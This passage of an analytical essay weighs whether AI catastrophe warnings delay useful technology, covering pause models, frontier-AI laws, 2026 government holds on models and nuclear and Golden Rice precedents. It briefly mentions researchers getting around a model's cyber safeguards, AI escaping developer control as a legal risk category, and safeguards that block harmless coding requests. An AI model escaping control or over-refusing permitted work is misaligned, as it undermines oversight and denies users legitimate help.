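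Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a reply to readers, he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered, but he thinks it could be one part of a more complex view. Häggström calls such caveats a "deniability clause". He fears that policymakers will remember the conclusion and forget the assumption, and the surgery comparison is easier to remember than the caveat.

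### How much danger prosperity is worth

The benefit in Bostrom's models is mostly longer life. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), starts with higher incomes instead. In his model, each year of using advanced AI makes people 10 percent richer and carries a fixed chance, δ, of ending humanity. Society chooses how many years to use it.

One more year is worth the risk as long as the growth it brings, g, exceeds that year's risk of catastrophe, δ, times the value of the life at stake. Jones measures that value in years of consumption. Americans behave as if a year of life were worth about $250,000, and each consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them. Society should stop when the ratio reaches g/δ.

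If the danger is 1 percent a year, g/δ is 10, and society should use AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. When that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Jones first uses a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. People then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. On a second common scale, the value of extra money falls faster and well-being has an upper limit. People then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have accepted a 4 percent risk. Even infinite wealth would not persuade them to accept much more risk.

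If the danger is 2 percent a year, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. They differ by much less than experts' estimates do, but on the logarithmic scale that difference is enough to change the recommendation from 40 years of use to none.

Jones finds an exception. If AI also lowers death rates, people may accept a large risk of extinction even if they care little about extra money, because the benefit, like the risk, is then measured in lives. This brings his conclusion close to Bostrom's. The claim that delay is deadly therefore depends mainly on AI improving medicine. Faster growth alone justifies much less risk, at least for people who are already well off. Extra income is worth more to people in poor countries, so they have more reason to accept the gamble.

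In Jones's simple model the yearly danger never falls, so there is nothing to gain by waiting. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow for pauses. Houlden later fixed an error in his code, and in the corrected version some pause is worthwhile under certain assumptions.

### When people cannot undo the harm

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how quickly an economy should adopt a risky technology. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that chatbots harm students.

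The longer people use a new technology without a disaster, the more confident they can be that it is safe. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful, and that if it is, the disaster takes ten years to appear on average. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is harmful falls to about 8 percent, and after 20 years to about 3 percent. A sector should switch to the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of disaster multiplied by the chance that the sector will be unable to switch back and by the lasting damage. The safest sectors switch first and the most dangerous ones last, and adoption speeds up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

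Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when the possible damage is large, a faster-improving technology should eventually spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more harm if it goes wrong. Fast growth also makes the future so valuable that society would lose far more from a permanent disaster than from a short delay.

Bostrom's model, by contrast, gives more reason to avoid delay, because people who die waiting for a treatment never benefit from it, whereas an economy can make up for adopting accounting software late. This suggests moving quickly with low-risk medical uses and slowly with uses that are dangerous and hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman reach a similar policy, in which each sector would ideally be taxed according to its potential for harm. Where that is impossible, they would prohibit the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of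 disaster is low enough. Like defenders of early standards, they find that companies left to themselves move too fast.

This case for patience assumes that evidence of danger arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. If people discover the harms only by using it, they learn less by holding back. The model also covers the use of AI, not its development, so it supports a staged rollout more directly than a halt to training.

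### Does waiting make safety research more productive?

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would harm the safety research it was meant to help. Safety researchers learn by trying methods on real models and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would have left them with GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought developers could already control fairly well. She pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose model to study and, in her view, produced mostly useless or misleading theories.

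She also expected pauses to end badly. Chips' performance for the price had been doubling every two and a half years, and she thought this would continue during a pause. After ten years, developers would have chips 16 times better for the price, and models might improve so suddenly that nobody had time to find and fix their faults. Meanwhile, some research would move underground or to countries with looser rules. A worldwide pause would avoid that, but she thought it unlikely, and feared that a body strong enough to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny.

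Her argument about research works best against an early pause, and Amodei makes the same point about 2023. It is a weak objection to a later pause. If researchers learn most from powerful models, the time to pause is when they have one, as Bostrom recommends. Researchers could still study the strongest existing model under a rule that stops the training of stronger ones or holds back their release.

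In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out when a pause does the most good. He models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. His numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which suggests that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI. Because these numbers are judgments rather than measurements, the comparisons between policies are more informative than the exact percentages.

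In this model, a powerful AI is dangerous for as long as people run it, and each advance to a stronger one adds further danger. Safety research reduces both dangers. The net benefit of a month's pause is therefore the danger it removes from the rest of the period, minus the danger of running the current AI for another month. Pausing is valuable at the start, when the current AI is fairly safe and most of the danger is still to come. Near the end, the current AI is very dangerous and little of the period is left for a pause to make safer. If safety research continues at its usual level, a pause that starts after about month 16 does more harm than good.

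Learning early is therefore usually best. Waiting has two possible advantages. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and what researchers learn from them may stay useful for longer. Gan tests both with a 12-month pause that moves computing power from building stronger models to safety research:

| Productivity of safety research by the end of the period | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to pause | Chance of catastrophe if the pause starts at once | Chance if it starts in the best month |
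|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

Even a tripling of productivity does not justify waiting if early lessons still apply to later models. Waiting helps noticeably only when early knowledge also becomes less useful, and even then it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points. The pause itself has a much larger effect, since every row starts from 75 percent.

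Gan and Bostrom disagree about late pauses because they disagree about when a system becomes dangerous. Bostrom's model assumes that catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can safely study a finished system for as long as they like. Gan thinks that keeping a powerful model running is itself risky. The more secure a company's containment is, the stronger the case for Bostrom's late pause. Gan's early pause is still much later than the one Belrose opposed, because it begins when AI can already do a software engineer's job.

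A regulator may also want to promise that the monthly risk will never exceed some ceiling and that development will be no more than a year late. The year stands for the lead over a rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes the rival in its model and similarly finds that the leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the rival overtakes it. Under both limits, a late pause may come after the risk has already exceeded the ceiling.

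Keeping both promises may be impossible. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without safety research. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, and each halving takes 2.9 months with all the company's computing power. That comes to about 17 months, which fits into the 30 available. But if research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both.

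One policy that can work is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then develop AI at the original pace. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the company can repeat its original research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. In the strictest version, customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, even if safety research is about 30 percent less productive than expected. If regulators can be confident that it is as productive as expected, they can choose a version in which customers lose only about 4 percent.

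The same plan would address part of Belrose's worry about a sudden jump. If companies return to the original pace after a pause, better chips do not speed up progress. But somebody has to hold them to that pace, and Belrose expected governments to lift a pause hastily. Gan therefore also considers a company that learns nothing during a year's pause and then uses its extra computing power to advance faster. In that case, an early pause still lowers the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because the company spends less time running the most dangerous models. This result assumes that an advance is no more dangerous when it happens faster, which Belrose disputes.

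Slowing down can also increase the risk of catastrophe without any sudden jump. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that limits the computing power for building stronger models keeps people living with dangerous models for longer. In one of Gan's examples, this raises the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points. Nobody has yet measured how much a month of safety research lowers that chance.

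## Whether warnings of catastrophe have slowed useful AI

Bostrom, Jones and Gan calculate when the benefits of a delay outweigh its harms, but none of them shows that warnings of catastrophe have delayed anything. The paralysis argument holds only if the warnings alarm the public, legislators or companies enough to delay useful products.

### The technopanic thesis

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, argue that warnings of catastrophe are slowing useful AI. They use "technopanic" to mean an intense reaction by the public, politicians and academics to a new technology. They object to fear as a tactic, though they accept that AI can do harm and that many of its critics are levelheaded. In their account, news outlets compete for attention, so the most extreme claims get the most coverage and duller risks get little. Policymakers may then adopt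 strict rules that "could chill or cancel beneficial innovation".

In their account, the panic built over about a year. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said one of the company's language models was sentient, and the public was sceptical. In February 2023 a New York Times columnist described a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Open letters about existential risk followed that spring, and by June *Time* magazine had "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover.

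The primer lists signs of panic, including religious language about end times, references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and failure to mention the drawbacks of those controls. Some of its examples fit this description well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal *American Affairs*, wanted a permanent ban on advanced AI across many industries.

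A collection of frightening articles does not show that readers changed their minds, and no legislature has adopted anything like Yudkowsky's or Cuenco's proposals. Calls for sweeping controls are also a poor sign of panic, because anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone will propose strong measures, whether their reasons are good or bad.

### What frightening headlines do to opinion

Other critics worry that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased software, misinformation and lost jobs, so too little is done about them. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

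*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this with three online experiments on 10,800 people. The experiments ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and in June with 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, a second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

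The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines compared with reading nothing. Asterisks mark results that remain statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses.

| Belief (and scale) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
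| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 result looks like evidence of distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. People in every group of that study thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

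The results give the technopanic thesis a little support, since the headlines did make people more worried about existential risk. But the rise was 0.28 on a five-point scale, only 7 percent of its range. Years of coverage could do more than five headlines, or less if people get used to it. None of the 19 outcomes the experiments measured was whether people would use AI. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 53 percent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year. The warnings did not keep most employees from using AI, though use might have grown faster without three years of them.

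### The laws that rest on catastrophic risk

The warnings have had a more visible effect on law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law about "catastrophic risk" from frontier models. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Illinois definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed in one of the ways described in the warnings: by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

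The EU's AI Act has a broader category, "systemic risk", which includes such catastrophes. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Even this lower threshold covered only "a handful of companies" in 2024, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (models with systemic risk) |
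|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold, in operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶, and over $100 million in computing costs | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Yearly revenue above which the main duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; protect whistleblowers | Similar to California's, plus registration with the state | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models |
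| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Depends on the incident |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Timing | In force since January 2026 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | Starts January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

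None of the three state laws makes a developer wait for permission to release a model. In Illinois, for example, a developer can publish its report on a new model the same day it releases the model. The EU has more power. From August 2026 the Commission can demand information about a model or order its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

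Legislators also weakened the American bills over time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and fined developers up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's bill began with similar fines, but an amendment later brought it close to SB 53.

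Supporters of the technopanic thesis could take some credit for the mildness of the surviving laws. Critics of SB 1047 fought it hard, so this mildness does not prove that alarm is harmless. Still, legislators who feared catastrophe, or whose voters did, have so far asked developers mostly for documentation and accident reports.

Companies cannot easily avoid these laws by moving to another state. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Brookings, a think tank, expects companies to adopt California's requirements everywhere because few would keep different safety practices in different states.

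### What compliance costs

Supporters and critics of these laws have both estimated the cost of complying with them. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a think tank that wanted stricter European rules, estimates the cost of the European Parliament's draft, which was more burdensome than the other versions then under negotiation. The estimate for each model includes five extra employees on San Francisco salaries, a second outside evaluation after the model fails the first, and about €360,000 for documentation and quality control. The total is about €1.4 million for a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, or 0.07 percent of an investment of almost €2 billion, and 1.34 percent of the investment for a model a hundredth of that size.

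The percentages look small partly because the investment includes the full price of the chips, which a company can reuse for other models. The cost of a single training run is a fairer comparison. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* estimates that the most expensive run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars. €1.4 million is about half of one percent of the cost of a $300 million run.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposed the New York bill. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he used language models to estimate, from the June 2025 version, that a frontier developer would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours to comply in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. He thinks the wide range shows how unpredictable the law would be. But even at $500 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $1.4 million.

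Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, either estimate equals about 20 minutes of spending. Neither includes the Illinois audit, but an audit costing ten times either estimate would equal less than four hours of spending.

The time that additional evaluations take could matter more than the money they cost. The Future Society assumed that they would take three months for a small model and more than five for one at the American threshold. They would seriously delay a release if a developer started them only when the model was otherwise ready, but developers already test during development. OpenAI spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards before it previewed GPT-5.6 in June 2026. Alex Bores, who wrote the New York bill, argued that it would mostly require what most AI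 companies were already doing, and would stop them from abandoning their safety plans under commercial pressure.

### Regulation that did reduce innovation

Studies of other regulation have found much larger effects. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies can do with personal data. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared funding for young technology firms in Europe and the United States before and after that date. Relative to America, the number of weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6 percent and the average deal shrank by 39.6 percent. Investors may have moved some money from Europe to America, which would widen the gap twice, as a European loss and an American gain.

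The regulation also seems to have reduced the supply of apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after the regulation took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. The economists used a model of the market to estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps, but they did not put a value on the privacy people gained.

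Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French firms, which face many additional labour rules once they have 50 employees. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that size, apparently because a successful innovation would push them past 50 employees. The economists estimate that the rules lower total innovation in France by about 5.4 percent. They found this loss in incremental improvements but not in radical inventions.

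These findings make it plausible that regulation can delay useful AI, but they apply poorly to the laws on catastrophic risk. The GDPR covered almost anyone who handled Europeans' data, including individual app developers, while the main duties in the American laws fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The French mechanism could in principle operate at that threshold, but a company with $490 million in revenue would save perhaps $2 million a year by staying below it, or 0.4 percent of its revenue, which is a weak reason to stop growing.

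The European evidence is more relevant to the EU's own AI rules, which apply regardless of a company's revenue. The Commission estimated in 2024 that training a model at its computing threshold costs tens of millions of euros. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross that threshold unless the Commission raises it, and a cost of a million euros per model would matter much more to them.

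Investment in frontier AI has not obviously slowed either. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in late 2026. The laws may have discouraged some smaller projects, which figures like these would not reflect.

### Two government holds in the summer of 2026

In June 2026 the United States government twice kept the public from using a new frontier model. Neither case involved the state laws.

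On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners who defend computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone but kept its older models available. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

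OpenAI's case was milder. Two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI agreed and began a preview on 26 June with 20 partners, according to The Stack, citing Bloomberg. Everyone else waited another 13 days, until 9 July. A White House official said the decision had been the company's and that "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

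Officials feared that foreign governments or criminals would use the models to find and exploit weaknesses in software. If attacks on vital systems count as catastrophic risk, these holds are the clearest evidence that concern about worst cases has delayed AI products. However, the holds did not come about in the way the technopanic thesis describes. The administration's vice president had warned against paralysing AI, and its president would call AI's dangers a hoax that September. A technical report prompted the Anthropic order. It described how Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find flaws in software. A source told Axios that the government intervened over GPT-5.6 because its abilities resembled those of Mythos.

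The first hold also looks like what critics of worst-case thinking complain about. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. If so, the order cut off every user while barely hindering attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic did improve its safeguards during the hold, and they now block the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. However, they also interrupt more harmless coding requests than before, and those interruptions continued after the hold ended.

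Both companies disliked how the government had acted, though neither rejected government involvement. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear legal process, and complained that this order did not follow one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected that such restrictions keep the best tools from people who defend computer systems and others, and asked for a repeatable process for later models.

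Users went two or three weeks without a new model's improvements over its predecessor. That loss is much smaller than the one in Bostrom's calculations, where delay postpones the benefits of superintelligence. The order against Anthropic could also have affected later models, because it barred some of the company's staff from using its best models.

An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June could make short delays routine. Fortune (2026) reports that it lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. If every developer used all 30 days and did no other preparation in that time, the public would get each model a month late. The lag would not grow from one model to the next, because developers could work on the next one during the wait.

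### Delays with ordinary causes

Privacy law has delayed AI products for longer than the two holds did. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored it four weeks later. In June 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after Ireland's regulator objected to its plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts. Europeans got the assistant nine months later.

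Lawsuits can also lead companies to withdraw products from some users. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025, after families sued it over harm to teenagers. In that case, the company feared liability for individual injuries.

Local opposition affects frontier AI more directly, because developers need data centres to train and run their models. Data Center Watch, which tracks such opposition, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed by early 2025. Residents mostly complained about electricity bills, water, noise and property values.

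Driverless cars face a more familiar kind of safety regulation. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The company then paused driverless freeway trips across the country but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

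That figure allows a rough estimate of how many more people could die because of a delay. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. If driverless cars did a tenth of the country's driving and reduced deaths by the same proportion as injury crashes, they would save about 3,200 lives a year, so reaching that point a year late would mean about 3,200 more deaths. Restricting the present fleet has a far smaller effect. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over the whole distance that Waymo studied. The freeway ban affects part of that driving, and some passengers can still make the trip on city streets. The effect would become serious if the ban lasted for years and kept the fleet from growing.

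Breast cancer screening is another example. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers at screening in one half of the group, while pairs of radiologists without it found 262 in the other half. The radiologists using AI raised no more false alarms, and they found about 1,400 more cancers early for every million women screened. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, or about 200 fewer per million women, though this difference could be due to chance.

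A country that adopts the software a year late therefore finds many cancers later than it could have. The trial does not show how many deaths earlier detection prevents, and some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. The trial took almost five years, from the first participants in 2021 to the final results in 2026, partly because researchers had to wait two years after each screening to count the cancers it had missed. Doctors usually want this sort of evidence before they change a screening programme, for reasons unrelated to fear of rogue AI.

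The laws on catastrophic risk do not cover this kind of product. The Swedish trial used software from ScreenPoint Medical, a small Dutch company whose product is far below the computing thresholds. The critics' argument is stronger for treatments not yet discovered, since researchers may need frontier models to find them.

| Product | Reason for the delay or restriction | Length | Who went without |
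|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks | 19 days | All users |
| GPT-5.6 | Fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks | 13 days | Everyone except about 20 partners |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Privacy | 4 weeks | Users in Italy |
| Meta's AI assistant in Europe | Privacy | 9 months | Users in the EU |
| Character.AI's open-ended chats | Harm to teenagers and resulting lawsuits | No end date | Users under 18 |
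| Waymo on freeways | Unsafe driving around a road closure | Since November 2026 | Passengers on freeway routes |
| AI-supported mammography | Need for medical evidence | Almost 5 years of trial | Women in programmes that waited for the results |

Excluding pauses that companies chose themselves, only two delays in the table came from fear of catastrophe, and they were the shortest. But they involved the most capable models, which people can use for almost anything, so people may lose more from a week without one than from a week without a narrower product.

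Many businesses are also slow to use available models. Only about a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as before. Getting the newest model three weeks late makes almost no difference to a business that has not yet adopted last year's models.

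## How early rules and accidents affected other technologies

Laws on frontier AI are too new to show the long-term effects of restriction, but other technologies have longer records. In some cases precaution kept people from using a product that would have saved lives, and in others an accident set the field back, sometimes for decades. The effects of precaution and accidents are hard to separate because governments often take their strictest precautions just after an accident.

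### Nuclear power

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Germany had no accident of its own, but it shut about half of its nuclear capacity that year and closed its last reactors in 2023.

In *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated that the closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits, then ran it as if the closed reactors were still operating. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). Germany fits Sunstein's example of a country that gives up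 nuclear power and burns more coal.

The often-quoted figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year comes from a 2019 draft of the same study, which put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The published cost is lower, so the number of deaths is probably lower too.

In return, Germany got a smaller chance of a nuclear accident, but by a rough calculation that was worth far less than the closures cost. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that Fukushima would cost ¥21.5 trillion, then about €175 billion. By then the world's reactors had run for a combined total of about 17,000 years, with two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one such accident every 850 years, an expected loss of about €200 million a year. The lowest estimate of the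 closures' cost is about 15 times that.

The study's weak point is its assumption that the reactors would otherwise have kept running. A 2002 German law would have closed the last of them in the early 2020s anyway, and the government had extended their lives only months before Fukushima. The harm also shrank with time, although that does not undo the earlier deaths from air pollution. *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) compared Germany with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before the phase-out. Germany's fossil fuel emissions fell more slowly than the mix's at first, but its renewables grew faster, and the gap in emissions had disappeared by 2023.

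After the Fukushima accident, Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012. Utilities burned more imported fuel, and electricity prices rose by up to 38 percent in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimated 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population, which would mean about 4,600 across the country. For comparison, they cite a projection of 130 deaths from the accident's radiation and an estimate of 1,232 from the evacuation.

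Prices may not explain all of those winter deaths. The government was also urging people to save electricity, and it asked for the largest savings in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. Fukushima's death toll is also a slightly imperfect comparison, because closing reactors could only prevent future accidents. Still, if the closures caused about 1,150 deaths a year, they would have saved lives overall only if they prevented an accident as deadly as Fukushima every 14 months.

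Better standards could probably have prevented both the Fukushima accident and the closures that followed. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences, but it did not raise them. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake's epicentre but stood on higher ground, and it shut down safely. A Japanese parliamentary commission called Fukushima a man-made disaster and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the government and the regulators.

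The American nuclear industry's decline followed a much smaller accident. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and about half of a reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, and researchers have found no deaths they can firmly attribute to it. American utilities did not order another reactor until 2008.

Orders for new US nuclear reactors were already declining before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They peaked in 1973, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and borrowing had become expensive. Construction costs were also rising quickly. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in 2016 that the cost per unit of capacity nearly tripled among reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident.

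The accident's own effect is clearer at plants still under construction. Utilities had to redesign them to meet new safety rules while paying interest on the money already spent. At Shoreham, on Long Island, the new rules called for an evacuation plan, and the county refused to take part. The owner spent about $6 billion on a plant that never sold power commercially.

An inexpensive reporting rule might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, the type of valve that later stuck open at Three Mile Island did so at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling water. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9 percent power, so it escaped damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors asked for clearer instructions to operators, but his warning never reached Three Mile Island.

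### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because the rice was kept off the market.

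They started from an earlier study of how much the rice could improve health in India and took its pessimistic scenario, in which the rice saves about 204,000 years of healthy life annually, only about 9 percent of what the country loses to vitamin A deficiency. They assumed that farmers could have started planting in 2002 and added up the losses over the next ten years, giving later years less weight.

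They also calculated that delay would look sensible only if the Indian government feared at least $1.7 billion of harm from the rice, or about $199 million a year over the decade. This figure is inferred rather than observed, and it assumes that officials were weighing costs and benefits. The model helps explain why opponents would raise new doubts shortly before a decision, because feared harms weigh more heavily when officials expect better information soon.

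The estimate's biggest problem is its start date, which assumes that Golden Rice was ready in 2002. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover call that idea "silly", according to Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*. In 2017, the institute developing the rice said it still had to breed the trait into suitable Asian varieties. Stone and Glover found little evidence that activists caused the delay, and Stone said the rice had not succeeded in test plots (Washington University in St. Louis, 2016). The two researchers also surveyed or interviewed more than 115 Philippine rice farmers and concluded that most commercial farmers would not grow Golden Rice.

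Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice to be ready in 2002, and that regulation itself slowed the breeding. Regulators approve each genetic insertion separately, so developers bred a single one into local varieties instead of testing many at once. That may be right, but the size of the loss is very uncertain because it depends on when the rice could have been ready. If that was 2010 at the earliest, India lost at most about 400,000 years of healthy life by 2012.

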